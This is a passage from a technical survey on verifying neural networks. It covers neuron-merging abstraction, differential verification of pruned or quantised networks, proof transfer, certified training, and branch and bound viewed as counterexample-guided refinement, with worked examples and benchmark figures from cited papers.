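N(x) ≤ S(x) + ε for every allowed x.

Adding ε to the output of S turns it into a sound abstraction, N̄(x) = S(x) + ε. For this, ε only has to be an upper bound on N(x) − S(x), because the abstraction remains sound if S is too high.

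If the bound holds in both directions, some counterexamples also carry over from S to N. If S(x) exceeds c + ε at some allowed x, then N(x) exceeds c. When the highest output of S lies between c − ε and c + ε, we can't tell from S and ε whether N ever exceeds c. In the two-line example, the smallest valid ε is 1, so we can conclude from S that N never exceeds 2.

*Exact and Asymptotically Complete Robust Verifications of Neural Networks via Ising Solvers* (2026) makes the same argument for pruned classifiers. If pruning changes each class score by at most τ, it changes the correct class's lead over any other class by at most 2τ. The original network is therefore robust if the correct class leads by more than 2τ in the pruned network on every allowed input.

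Finding ε can be as hard as proving the original property. If pruning deletes everything, S is the constant 0, and the smallest upper bound on N(x) − S(x) is the highest output of N, which the verifier already had to bound. If pruning deletes nothing, ε is 0, but verifying S is the original problem. The method can save work only between these extremes, when S is much easier to verify than N and the two are similar enough for their difference to be easy to bound. Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) note in *Revisiting Differential Verification* that deciding whether two ReLU networks stay within ε of each other is coNP-complete, the same worst-case difficulty as proving a property of one network.

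A bound ε that holds on an input region can be reused in many proofs, because it holds for every threshold c and on every smaller region inside the original.

### Computing ε by following the difference

A simple way to get ε is to bound each network separately and subtract the ranges. As in the earlier example with ReLU(x) and ReLU(1.4x), this ignores that both values depend on the same x. For N(x) = 2.1x and S(x) = 2x, with x between −1 and 1, it gives ε = 4.1, although the true difference never exceeds 0.1.

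Paulsen, Wang and Wang (2020), in *ReluDiff*, keep this connection by pairing the neurons of two networks with the same structure and tracking the difference within each pair. If u and u′ are the values of two paired neurons, and w and w′ are the weights on their outgoing connections, then

w′u′ − wu = w′·(u′ − u) + (w′ − w)·u.

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. ReluDiff sums these terms for each neuron and then applies ReLU case by case. For instance, if a neuron is always active in both networks, the difference passes through unchanged, and if it is always inactive in both, the difference becomes zero.

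In the paper's example, the second network is a copy of the first with its weights rounded to whole numbers. One neuron's weighted sum changes from 1.9x₁ − 2.1x₂ to 2x₁ − 2x₂, a difference of 0.1x₁ + 0.1x₂. With x₁ between 4 and 6 and x₂ between 1 and 5, this difference lies between 0.5 and 1.1. Two layers later, ReluDiff bounds the difference between the networks' outputs to the range −0.53 to 6.81, while computing each network's output range separately and subtracting gives −25.76 to 22.93.

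When the bound is too loose, ReluDiff halves the range of the input that it estimates has the most influence on the difference, then analyses each half. This refines ε without restoring any neurons. In the two-line example, splitting the inputs at 0.99 gives ε = 0 on the lower part and ε = 1 on the upper part.

Paulsen and colleagues tested ReluDiff on networks whose weights they had shortened from 32 to 16 bits. They set ε to 0.05 for ACAS Xu, where scores run from −0.5 to 0.5, and to 1 for MNIST, where scores typically lie between −10 and 10. ReluDiff proved 745 of 842 queries, including some on a network for recognising human activities. Two ordinary verifiers, run on a combined network that computes the difference, each proved at most 413, and neither could prove that two identical networks were equal.

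*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) tightens the bounds by replacing constant limits on the difference after each ReLU with linear ones. It also gives some early differences their own variables, so their errors can cancel in later layers. On ACAS Xu, it proved every query for ε = 0.05. For ε = 0.01, it left 5 undecided, while an improved version of ReluDiff left 52.

The bounds still grow quickly with the size of the input region. The next table gives the average ε after one pass through an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, when every pixel may change by the stated number of grey levels out of 255.

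| Change per pixel | Improved ReluDiff | NeuroDiff |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 1.60 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 1.30 |

Five grey levels correspond to a perturbation of about 0.02, the smaller of the two sizes used in the ARVerifier experiments. An ε of 0.56 is large for networks that differ only in the rounding of their weights, and pruning usually changes the weights much more than rounding does.

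### Pruned networks and distilled students

Teuber and colleagues tested pruned networks directly, some of them retrained after pruning. Their tool, VeryDiff, uses zonotopes, which describe each neuron's value as a constant plus multiples of unknowns between −1 and 1. The zonotopes for the original network, the pruned network and their difference share some of these unknowns, so common terms can cancel. VeryDiff proved that the two networks' outputs stay within the chosen ε of each other on 150 ACAS Xu queries and 352 MNIST queries, compared with 121 and 175 for α,β-CROWN. On MNIST, α,β-CROWN found more counterexamples, 110 to VeryDiff's 62.

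The VeryDiff paper warns that the speed-ups may shrink when the two networks' weights differ more. This is a particular problem for distillation, which the paper lists as a use of equivalence verification. VeryDiff needs both networks to have the same number of layers, although it can pad narrow layers with zeros. A student trained from scratch may have fewer layers, and even if it has the same number, its neurons need not correspond to the teacher's. Subtracting one network's neuron values from the other's would then cancel little, and an ordinary verifier would have to analyse a combined network larger than the teacher alone.

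Two classifiers whose scores differ by at most a small ε can still choose different classes if the top two scores are almost equal. Tracking the difference between the networks slowed VeryDiff down when it had to prove that their classes always match. Teuber and colleagues therefore require a match only where the original network's confidence is at least δ. For δ = 0.9, the winning score leads every other by at least ln(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, so the class stays the same if each score changes by less than half of that. On pruned networks that classify particle jets for CERN's Large Hadron Collider, VeryDiff proved 77 such queries and α,β-CROWN proved 18. In this comparison, the pruned network is the one in use, and the original is the trusted reference.

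*Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) has since applied the same construction to robustness and, in its introductory example, proves that two copies of a network differ by exactly zero.

### Transferring proofs between versions

Proof transfer reuses work from verifying one network to speed up verifying another. It needs no ε, because the verifier checks the final result on the second network.

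*Proof Transfer for Fast Certification of Multiple Approximate Neural Networks* (Ugare, Singh and Misailovic, 2022) presents FANC, a tool that saves templates from the original network. A template is a set of values at an intermediate layer from which the later layers cannot produce a forbidden output. FANC adapts the templates to a version of the network that has been pruned or quantised (given less precise weights), then rechecks them on that version's later layers. If all the values possible at that layer for a new query fall inside a valid template, the verifier can stop there. This made verification with DeepZ, which computes bounds with zonotopes, up to 4.1 times as fast.

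Reusing templates does not always save much time. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studies reuse between queries on a single network and finds that a naive strategy can hurt performance. In one MNIST experiment with 750,000 queries, the existing strategy covered 57.8% of queries with templates and was 1.28 times as fast as using no templates. The paper's own tool, FASTCERT, covered 85.2% but was only 1.41 times as fast as using none, perhaps because every query must pass through the early layers before it reaches a template.

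*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) transfers case splits instead. Its verifier starts the search on an updated network from a tree of splits based on the original proof, and favours the splits that helped most in that proof. Unlike FANC with DeepZ, this verifier is complete. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a related method that reuses impossible combinations of splits across queries on the same network.

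All the transfers between networks start with a proof about the original, so they don't help if the original is too hard to verify. One could try the reverse and use the splits that worked on a pruned network to guide the search on the original. The result would be sound because the verifier would recompute every bound, but the splits might be less useful than they were on the pruned network.

*Incremental Randomized Smoothing Certification* (2023) provides a statistical guarantee instead. Randomised smoothing classifies an input by a majority vote over many noisy copies of it. If a network picks the winning class on 90% of the copies, and its compressed version disagrees with the original on at most 2%, the compressed version picks that class on at least 88%. Estimating the disagreement takes fewer samples than certifying the compressed network from scratch. The guarantee holds only with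 high probability, and it covers the majority vote, not the network's answer on a single input.

The table compares these methods with sound merging.

| Method | Guarantee for the large network | Refinement | Main cost | Reduction achieved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound merging | Upper bounds carry over | Restore neurons | Repeated verifier runs | At most 4% of neurons with ARVerifier on a four-layer MNIST network |
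| Pruning or distillation, small network in use | None | Not needed | Retraining and some accuracy | 112 neurons to 27 by pruning |
| Pruning or distillation with a proved ε | Upper bounds carry over, raised by ε | Divide the input region | Analysing both networks | 32-bit weights to 16-bit with ReluDiff |
| Proof transfer to a compressed version | None beyond the original proof | More case splits, if the verifier is complete | Verifying the original first | Up to 4.1 times as fast with FANC |

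## Which properties of a network decide whether abstraction succeeds?

Merging depends on redundant neurons. A neuron is redundant for accuracy if removing it changes few answers on test data, and redundant for proof if merging it keeps the abstract network's highest output at or below the threshold c. A network can have many neurons that are redundant in one sense but few in the other, because accuracy averages over typical inputs while a proof depends on the worst allowed input.

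Ashok and colleagues tested DeepAbstract on a six-layer network with 300 neurons per layer. DeepAbstract could remove more than twice as many neurons with little loss of accuracy as it could while still lifting proofs, so this network had more redundancy for accuracy than for proofs. The earlier three-neuron example shows the opposite, because merging all three neurons gives poor predictions, but a verifier can still use the merged network to prove a loose bound.

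The neurons that can be removed with little loss of accuracy seem to be mostly in the later layers. When Ashok and colleagues let accuracy fall to about 95%, layers four to six shrank to around 30 neurons each, whether they had started with 50 or 500. They suspect that the early layers do the necessary processing and the later ones pass on low-dimensional information. Ladner and Althoff, who use proved ranges, also kept more neurons in early layers than in late ones.

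### Width

A layer must be extremely wide before geometry guarantees that it contains some close matches, although any increase in width gives more pairs to choose from.

Each neuron has a vector of d incoming weights, one for each neuron in the preceding layer. A bias counts as one more weight. Because ReLU(kz) = k·ReLU(z) for positive k, we can rescale each neuron so that this vector has length at most 1. We then pick neurons one at a time, each more than ε away from all those already picked, until none qualifies. Every remaining neuron is within ε of a picked one and is a candidate for merging with it.

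Balls of radius ε/2 around the picked vectors do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius 1 + ε/2. Comparing volumes shows that the number of picked neurons is at most

(1 + ε/2)ᵈ / (ε/2)ᵈ = (1 + 2/ε)ᵈ.

A layer therefore has guaranteed matches only if it has more neurons than this bound. For ε = 0.5, the bound is 3,125 at d = 5 and about 10¹⁷⁹ at d = 256. The first hidden layer of an ACAS Xu network has five inputs but only 50 neurons, so no match is guaranteed even there. A distance of 0.5 is also large for vectors of length 1, and for ε = 0.1 the bound at d = 5 rises to about 4.1 million.

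A sharper bound would not help in high dimensions. Covering the unit ball takes at least (1/ε)ᵈ balls of radius ε, so at d = 256 the unit ball can hold at least 2²⁵⁶ vectors with no two within 0.5 of each other. Random unit vectors in that space are nearly perpendicular, so they are about 1.4 apart. Close matches in a wide layer must therefore come from structure that training creates.

Low rank would be one such structure. If the weight vectors of a 256-neuron layer all lay in a three-dimensional subspace, the exponent would be 3 and the procedure would pick at most 125 neurons. The remaining neurons, at least 131 of them, would each have a match within 0.5.

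On MNIST, DeepAbstract and LiNNA both removed a larger share of neurons from wider networks. Those experiments were reasonably well controlled because they held depth fixed, but they measured accuracy, and there is less evidence that the same pattern holds for proofs. Ladner and Althoff report reductions similar to DeepAbstract's, with proved bounds, on networks with 100, 200 and 500 neurons per layer, but for a perturbation of only 0.001.

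However, widening a network also loosens its interval bounds. Mao, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation*, study how tight these bounds are. Interval bound propagation (IBP) computes each neuron's range from the ranges in the preceding layer. They define tightness as the width of the smallest box that contains the true outputs, divided by the width of the box that IBP returns. For a two-layer linear network with random weights, tightness is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of hidden neurons. At 500 neurons it is about 0.056, so the interval bounds are about 18 times too wide.

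This happens because interval arithmetic adds the absolute values of the 500 products through which an input affects the output. These products have random signs, so they mostly cancel in the network itself. Replacing merged neurons with ranges also loses this cancellation, although Mao and colleagues did not test merging.

### Depth

The error bound described earlier for DeepAbstract grows exponentially with depth. If the absolute incoming weights of each neuron add up to at most s, an error of e in one layer can become as large as sᵏ·e after k more layers.

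The bound usually grows much faster than the error itself. For example, in layers of 100 neurons with random weights of variance 2/100, a common starting point for training, s is about 11.3, so four layers multiply the bound by about 16,000. Actual errors partly cancel, and about half the ReLUs block them, so a typical error stays roughly the same size. Training changes the weights, so these figures only illustrate how an abstract network can remain accurate after its error bound has become useless.

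Mao and colleagues prove a similar result for interval bounds. In a six-layer linear network with random weights and at least 500 neurons in every hidden layer, tightness is at most 0.056³, or about 0.0002. They also find that tightness falls exponentially with depth in untrained ReLU networks.

Ladner and Althoff's experiment on MNIST networks with two, four and six layers of 256 neurons comes closest to a controlled test of how depth affects proofs on abstracted networks. CORA verified every image on the reduced networks at all three depths. But the merged neurons' values never exceeded 0.01, so merging introduced little error for later layers to amplify. Depth probably does more harm when a tool merges neurons that differ noticeably, as DeepAbstract does.

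### Training for stable neurons

Training can make abstraction easier by producing stable neurons, which tools such as LEO and REDNet can remove or simplify without error.

Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018), in *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, add a penalty for unstable neurons to the training loss. If a neuron's weighted sum lies between l and u over the allowed perturbations, the penalty is

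−tanh(1 + u·l).

When l and u have the same sign, their product is positive and the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. When they have opposite signs, the product is negative and the penalty rises towards 1. The penalty is smooth, so gradient descent can reduce it.

Of two MNIST networks that differed only in this penalty, the penalised one had 16% as many unstable neurons as the other. An exact verifier ran 65 times as fast on it, but the network's accuracy was one percentage point lower. Weaker penalties that lowered accuracy by less than half a point sped up verification by a factor of 4 to 13.

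The next table compares networks trained with and without the penalty. "Proved" is the share of test images for which the verifier proved robustness within 120 seconds.

| Images and perturbation | Accuracy without | Accuracy with | Proved without | Proved with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.94% | 98.68% | 91.58% | 94.33% |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75% | 97.33% | 77.99% | 80.68% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64% | 61.12% | 45.53% | 45.93% |
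| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69% | 40.45% | 7.09% | 20.27% |

On CIFAR-10, the larger perturbation gave the largest gain, but accuracy fell by ten points. At 2/255, the penalty lowered accuracy by 3.5 points and produced almost no gain.

All these networks also had sparse weights, which mattered even more. On MNIST at 0.1, the verifier proved only 19% of the images it tried on an ordinary adversarially trained network (one trained on images perturbed by an attack), with an hour for each. Adding an ℓ1 penalty raised this to 82.17% with a two-minute limit, and deleting very small weights raised it to 89.13%. Accuracy fell by only 0.18 points. LEO's exact reductions also depended on an ℓ1 penalty.

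Xiao and colleagues' larger penalised network was harder to verify than their smaller one. On MNIST at 0.3, it was slightly more accurate, but the verifier proved only 59.60% of the images robust, compared with 80.68% for the smaller network. Part of the difference may come from the cruder bounds they used to train the larger network.

### Certified training

Certified training uses the verifier's bounds, usually from IBP, to compute an upper bound on the loss over all allowed perturbations, and adjusts the weights to lower it. *CTBENCH* (2024) compares the main methods on one architecture with carefully tuned settings. MTL-IBP mixes the IBP loss with adversarial training. The table shows ordinary accuracy before the slash and certified accuracy after it.

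| Images and perturbation | Standard training | Adversarial training | IBP | MTL-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 99.50% | 99.47% | 98.87% / 98.26% | 99.18% / 98.37% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 91.27% | 88.67% | 67.49% / 55.99% | 78.82% / 64.41% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 91.27% | 78.71% | 48.51% / 35.28% | 54.28% / 35.41% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 47.96% | 46.78% | 26.77% / 19.82% | 35.97% / 27.73% |

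The verifier could not certify any of the first ten images for the adversarially trained networks, even with 1,000 seconds per image. All the networks had the same architecture, so training alone determined whether verification was feasible. The drop in accuracy is negligible on MNIST but severe on CIFAR-10, where MTL-IBP loses 12 points at the smaller perturbation and 37 at the larger one.

Certified networks have few unstable neurons. On MNIST with perturbations of up to 0.1, IBP training left about a third as many unstable neurons as a strong adversarial method did. *CTBENCH* estimates the share of unstable neurons by sampling 50 perturbed copies of each image. This can miss some, but on certified networks its estimates were close to IBP's upper bounds. Mao and colleagues put the share at about 1% for the networks and perturbations typical of this field. In an average ACAS Xu region, Lahav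 and Katz failed to prove stability for about 30% of the neurons, although those regions were large.

IBP training also switches neurons off, because an inactive neuron adds no width to the bounds. Standard training leaves 43% of neurons active on an unperturbed MNIST image. At a perturbation of 0.1, MTL-IBP left fewer neurons active than IBP did but was more accurate, so its higher accuracy did not depend on having more active neurons. Different neurons can be inactive on different images, so a tool can delete the inactive ones for one query but not necessarily for all.

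Tighter interval bounds should also help methods that replace neurons with ranges. On a small CIFAR-10 network trained for perturbations of 2/255, Mao and colleagues measured a tightness of 0.001 after adversarial training and 0.803 after IBP training. Accuracy was lower with IBP training, at 63.0% compared with 81.2%.

None of the merging papers discussed above compares the same architecture with and without certified training, so its benefit for merging is an inference. The networks that are easiest to shrink may also be the ones that least need shrinking. Removing stable neurons saves no case splits, and REDNet sped up α,β-CROWN only modestly, so the benefit may be small in practice.

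Recent work still relies on interval bounds. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) describes interval bound propagation (IBP) as the core of all recent leading methods. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) uses adversarially trained networks, which are usually more accurate, as teachers for certified ones.

### Do trained networks contain duplicate or low-rank neurons?

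The results already described suggest that exact duplicates are rare and approximate ones are common. LEO could not replace a single always-active neuron with an exact combination of others, while LiNNA, which allows small errors, could replace most neurons in wide MNIST networks. Late layers could also be shrunk to about 30 neurons, which suggests that they are approximately low rank. But LiNNA and DeepAbstract measured similarity on data, so their results show that neurons are redundant for accuracy, but not necessarily for proof.

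### Small input regions

The same network can be easy to abstract for one query and hard for another. Suppose every input may change by up to r, and a neuron in the first hidden layer has weighted sum z at the centre of this input region. That sum can change by at most r·Σ|w|, where w ranges over the neuron's incoming weights, so the neuron is stable if |z| is at least that large. For example, if z = 0.3 and Σ|w| = 10, the neuron is stable for every r up to 0.03. A smaller region leaves fewer unstable neurons. It also narrows the range of every neuron, so replacing one with a constant or an interval adds less error.

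Ladner and Althoff tested this directly on networks with six layers of 200 neurons. In the table, the merging tolerance is fixed at a coarse 0.1 and only the perturbation changes. "Proofs kept" is the share of images verified on the original network that CORA could still verify on the reduced one.

| Perturbation | Sigmoid: neurons kept | Sigmoid: proofs kept | ReLU: neurons kept | ReLU: proofs kept |
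|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 24% | 69% | 55% | 76% |
| 0.002 | 16% | 94% | 36% | 95% |
| 0.001 | 13% | 98% | 31% | 92% |

Shrinking the region let the tool remove more neurons from the sigmoid network while keeping more proofs. The same was true of the ReLU network, except for a small drop in proofs at the end.

The success of abstraction also depends on the input image. Neighbouring pixels often have similar colours, and a convolutional layer gives them similar values. For one CIFAR-10 picture of a truck and a perturbation of 0.01, Ladner and Althoff took a layer that copies the pixels and merged its 3,072 neurons into 21 groups. A picture with more varied colours would presumably need more groups.

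### Large safety margins

The safety margin of a true property is the gap between the threshold c and the network's highest output over the allowed inputs. A merge is harmless if it raises the highest output by no more than this gap. In the three-neuron example, the highest output is 28. The table shows which merged networks still suffice to prove that the output never exceeds c.

| Threshold c | Safety margin | Merges that still give a proof |
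|---|---|---|
| 50 | 22 | All three neurons into one |
| 38 | 10 | First with third, or second with third |
| 34 | 6 | First with third |
| 30 | 2 | None |

The margin and the region are connected, because shrinking the region can only lower the highest output, and so widen the margin.

There is little direct evidence on margins. *How robust accuracy suffers from certified training with convex relaxations* (2023) reports more unstable neurons for larger perturbations and for data whose classes lie closer together. But it counts unstable neurons during training, and its margin is the distance between classes, not the gap below c. A direct test would fix the network and the input region, vary only c, and record the smallest abstract network that still gives a proof. As c approaches the network's true maximum, any merge that raises the maximum eventually makes the proof fail, and a refinement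 loop has to undo it.

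## Is branch and bound already a form of abstraction refinement?

Branch and bound, the method behind α,β-CROWN and most other leading verifiers, keeps every neuron and simplifies the activation functions instead. It follows almost the same loop as CEGAR, adding detail whenever a bound is too loose. Li, Song and Li (2026) argue in *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* that it should also use the spurious counterexample to decide where to add detail, as CEGAR does.

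Simplifying activation functions is an older idea than merging neurons. Pulina and Tacchella introduced it in 2010, in *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks*. They enclosed the sigmoid curve in a series of intervals and narrowed them whenever a counterexample was spurious. Their networks had a few dozen neurons at most.

### The triangle relaxation and its gap

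Suppose the weighted sum z of an unstable neuron lies between l and u, where l is negative and u is positive. The true output follows ReLU's bent line. The triangle relaxation allows every point in the triangle with corners (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u), so the output can be as high as

u(z − l)/(u − l).

The relaxation gap is the distance between this upper line and ReLU(z). It is zero at both ends of the range and largest at z = 0, where it equals −ul/(u − l). For a neuron that ranges from −4 to 4, the largest gap is 2.

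Fast verifiers replace the two lower sides of the triangle with a single line αz and tune the slope α between 0 and 1. Each neuron's output then lies between two straight lines, so the verifier can bound the network's output by a linear function of the input.

These lines preserve some of the relations between neurons that plain ranges lose. In the toy network y = ReLU(x) + 2·ReLU(−x), with x between −1 and 2, the upper lines are 2(x + 1)/3 and (2 − x)/3. The output is therefore at most 2(x + 1)/3 + 2(2 − x)/3 = 2, which is the true maximum, whereas the ranges alone give an upper bound of 4.

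The triangles can still cause a false alarm. Swisa and Katz (2025), in *Learning to Split*, use a small network with the output

y = a − b, where a = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and b = ReLU(2x₁),

with x₁ between −1 and 1 and x₂ between 0 and 1. The output never exceeds 0, because a and b are both zero when x₁ is not positive, and b is larger than a when it is. Suppose the forbidden outputs are y > 0.25. The weighted sum of a ranges from −2 to 1, so its upper line is (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3. At (0, 0) this line allows a = 2/3 while b is 0, so the relaxed network returns 2/3 where the original returns 0.

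A case split on a removes its gap completely:

- If a is active, it equals x₁ − x₂. Since x₁ is then at least x₂, which is never negative, b is active too, and y = −x₁ − x₂ is at most 0.
- If a is inactive, it equals 0, and y = −b is at most 0.

Both subproblems are proved, so the property holds. Splitting b first would require a second split. The half where b is inactive is proved immediately, but in the other half a still ranges from −1 to 1, and the bound of 0.5 is too high to prove the property.

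The best neuron to split also depends on the query. Swisa and Katz ask whether y can be −0.5 or lower, and prefer to split b because that rules out half the problem at once. (They also state that splitting a never settles the sign of b, which is incorrect for the half where a is active.)

### How the steps match CEGAR

The table sets branch and bound beside BLAST's run on the locking loop.

| Step | BLAST on the locking loop | Branch and bound |
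|---|---|---|
| Abstract model | The program, seen only through the chosen predicates | The network, with a triangle in place of each unstable ReLU |
| Alarm | A path to an illegal `unlock` | An output bound above the threshold |
| Check | Follow the path in the real program | Run the original network on the suspected input |
| Refinement | Add the predicate `new = old` | Split on the sign of one neuron's weighted sum |

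The loop must end because each split fixes one more neuron. Once every neuron is fixed, the network is linear and the relaxation is exact.

With fixed triangles, a split can only tighten the bound or leave it unchanged. This corresponds to the condition N̄′(x) ≤ N̄(x) for restoring merged neurons. α,β-CROWN tunes its slopes again for each subproblem, so its bounds can occasionally get worse after a split. In *Mining Verdict Boundaries for Neural Network Verification*, Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that on five image classifiers, between 96.6% and 99.9% of the steps from a subproblem to its successor did not worsen the bound.

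### Where the match is loose

In basic CEGAR, refinement produces one new model of the whole system, whereas a case split produces two subproblems, and the verifier has to prove both. Splitting one of them further adds no detail to the other. If every subproblem needs another split, the number of subproblems doubles with each round, up to 2ᴺ for N unstable neurons.

This difference is smaller than it looks. *Lazy Abstraction*, the method behind BLAST, also refines only the part of the model where the false alarm arose. Predicate abstraction can need 2ˡ abstract states for l predicates. Merging avoids the doubling in its own refinement loop, but the back-end verifier still splits cases on every abstract network.

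A more important difference is that branch and bound works without counterexamples. The basic version that Ren and colleagues print never tests a suspected input. It keeps splitting until the bound is good enough or every neuron is fixed. Many rules for choosing the next neuron ignore counterexamples as well:

- BaBSR estimates how much each split would tighten the bound.
- Polarity prefers neurons whose ranges are evenly balanced around zero.
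- FSB tries out promising splits and compares the bounds they give.

BaBSR and FSB both use bounds from the subproblem that failed, so Li and colleagues overstate the case when they call such refinement "blind". An earlier rule, Sum of Infeasibilities, published in 2022, uses the relaxed solution itself. As Swisa and Katz describe it, the rule favours the neurons whose values in that solution violate the ReLU equation most.

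### Choosing a split from the counterexample

Li and colleagues' method, DRG-BaB, begins with the linear bound that the verifier has already computed. Written for forbidden outputs y > c, this bound has the form

y ≤ w₁x₁ + … + wₖxₖ + d.

If its maximum over the input ranges is above c, the tool needs an input where the maximum occurs. A linear function on a box is largest at a corner, so the tool takes the upper end of xᵢ's range if wᵢ is positive and the lower end if wᵢ is negative. (Li and colleagues bound a safety margin from below, so the signs in their formulas are reversed.)

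They considered two other ways to find this input. Linear programming would give the exact worst point of the relaxed network, but it runs on the CPU and would slow down a verifier that bounds thousands of subproblems at once on a GPU. A gradient attack is fast, but when it fails, it returns an input that satisfies the property, which does not show where the relaxation is loose.

The tool runs the original network on the chosen corner. If the output really is forbidden, the search is over. Otherwise the counterexample is spurious, and the tool gives each unstable neuron the score

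|A| · (upper line − ReLU), evaluated at the counterexample.

A is the neuron's coefficient in the linear bound, so it measures how strongly an error in this neuron affects the bound. The gap counts only if the bound uses the neuron's upper line, which in this setting means A is positive. Li and colleagues leave out errors from the lower line because the verifier can reduce those by tuning α, whereas the upper line is fixed by l and u and only a split can improve it. They call this one-sided quantity the directional relaxation gap.

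Their example has two neurons with equal coefficients:

| Neuron's range | Weighted sum at the counterexample | Upper line there | ReLU there | Gap there | Largest gap anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 to 18 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| −4 to 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

A rule based on width would split the wider neuron, while DRG-BaB splits the narrower one and removes twice as much error. The last column, which is not in the paper, shows that ranking the neurons by their largest possible gap also selects the narrower one, without using a counterexample. The example is therefore good evidence against using width, but it does not establish that the counterexample is needed.

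The corner is also only a substitute for the true worst point. In the network y = a − b, the relaxed output is highest at (0, 0), which is not a corner. With the best slope for b, α = 1/6, the bound is 2/3 − x₂/3, which does not depend on x₁. Li and colleagues' formula breaks the tie by choosing (−1, 0). There a has a gap of 1/3 and b scores zero, so the tool splits a, which is the better choice. If tuning stopped at a slope slightly below 1/6, the corner would be (1, 0), where the gap of a is also zero, and the scores would not help the tool choose between a and b.

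After the first split, the corner may violate the sign conditions that define the subproblem, because the formula uses only the input ranges. This cannot make a proof unsound, and a forbidden output at that corner is still a real counterexample to the original query. But the tool may choose its next split based on an input that the subproblem has already excluded.

### What DRG-BaB achieved

Li and colleagues built DRG-BaB into α,β-CROWN and tested it on three CIFAR-10 networks and one MNIST network. The table gives the mean number of branches, with the median in brackets, and the mean time.

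| Network | BaBSR | DRG-BaB | FSB |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 Deep | 1,699 (1), 9.80 s | 8 (0), 7.07 s | 6 (0), 10.27 s |
| CIFAR-10 Wide | 33,533 (5), 25.18 s | 52,884 (4), 30.90 s | 19,768 (3), 19.61 s |
| CIFAR-10 Base | 63,474 (52), 40.66 s | 48,757 (50), 29.37 s | 34,936 (32), 26.11 s |
| MNIST ConvBig | 911 (0), 8.53 s | 996 (0), 9.64 s | 651 (0), 8.40 s |

DRG-BaB was faster on average than BaBSR on two of the four networks and slower on the other two. FSB needed the fewest branches on all four and was fastest on three. Li and colleagues treat FSB as a reference point because trying out splits takes more computation and memory, but FSB was usually the better choice in this experiment for someone who only wants an answer.

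A few hard queries dominate the means. The paper's time totals imply 100 queries for each CIFAR-10 network, so BaBSR's mean of 1,699 branches on the Deep network is about 170,000 branches in total. The median is 1, so a single query could account for most of them. DRG-BaB was at least as fast as BaBSR on 98% of the Deep queries and 93% of the Wide ones, so it usually helps a little, but its worst cases on the Wide network were slow.

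Li and colleagues also replaced parts of the score to see which ones matter. The next table gives the mean number of branches.

| Version | Deep | Wide |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | 8 | 52,884 |
| Gap measured at the centre of the domain | 11 | 79,847 |
| Gap replaced by the height of the upper line at zero | 11,385 | 96,097 |
| Coefficients replaced by the original network's gradients | 310,939 | 695,209 |

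Measuring the gap at the centre doesn't require a counterexample, and it did almost as well as the full score on the Deep network. On the Wide network it needed about 50% more branches than the full score, so the counterexample helped more there, but BaBSR did better than both. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from combining the gap with the coefficients of the relaxed network.

Ignoring the lower line also made a large difference. On Base queries that both versions solved, a score that counted the gaps on both sides needed 43,855 branches on average, compared with 578 for the one-sided score. On the Deep network, the averages were 976 and 9. (The paper's overall count of wins is unreliable. The rows for the three networks add up to 124, but the printed total is 63.)

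### Using every spurious counterexample at once

A counterexample can also guide refinement without a case split. In 2021, *Improving Neural Network Verification through Spurious Region Guided Refinement* introduced DeepSRGR, which uses all the points where the relaxed network violates the property. Any real counterexample must be among these points, so the tool can restrict each neuron to the values it takes on them. It finds these narrower ranges by linear programming, rebuilds the relaxation and repeats. If no violating points remain, the property holds.

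The network y = a − b shows how this works. The relaxed output can exceed 0.25 only if

(x₁ − x₂ + 2)/3 − ReLU(2x₁) > 0.25,

which forces x₁ − x₂ below 0.25. The weighted sum of a now ranges from −2 to 0.25 instead of −2 to 1, and its upper line falls to (x₁ − x₂ + 2)/9. The relaxed output is then at most 2/9, or about 0.22, which proves the property without a split.

Using counterexamples this way avoids depending on one arbitrary corner and creates no extra subproblems. However, it requires the linear programming that Li and colleagues avoided because it is slow, and repeated tightening may stop making progress before it reaches a proof. Case splits can then complete the proof.

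### Other ways to shorten the search

Swisa and Katz use reinforcement learning to train a program that chooses the splits in Marabou. The program first imitates existing rules and then learns from the size of the search that follows each choice. They report that it cut the average time on ACAS Xu by 5.88% to 56.20%. The largest reduction is relative to the weakest of three existing rules, and the smallest is relative to the strongest on the same robustness queries. Sum of Infeasibilities supplies one of the program's inputs but was not among the three rules, so the experiment does not show whether learning improves on a rule that uses the relaxed solution.

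Choosing which subproblem to examine next can matter as much as choosing which neuron to split. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (Zhang, Bandara and colleagues, 2025) presents Oliva, which first visits the subproblems most likely to contain a real counterexample. It estimates this likelihood from the number of splits so far and how badly the bound fails. Oliva was up to 80 times as fast as the same verifier with a simple queue, with a median speed-up of about 2.2. The gains were largest for false properties, as one would expect, because a proof has to cover every subproblem regardless of order. Oliva also solved more queries than α,β-CROWN, but Zhang and colleagues list only an eight-core processor for their test machine, and α,β-CROWN gets much of its speed from graphics processors.

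Ren and colleagues reduced the average verification time by 17% to 30% by skipping subproblems. Since bounds nearly always improve along a path, their tool makes several splits at once and then searches for the point where the proof first succeeds.

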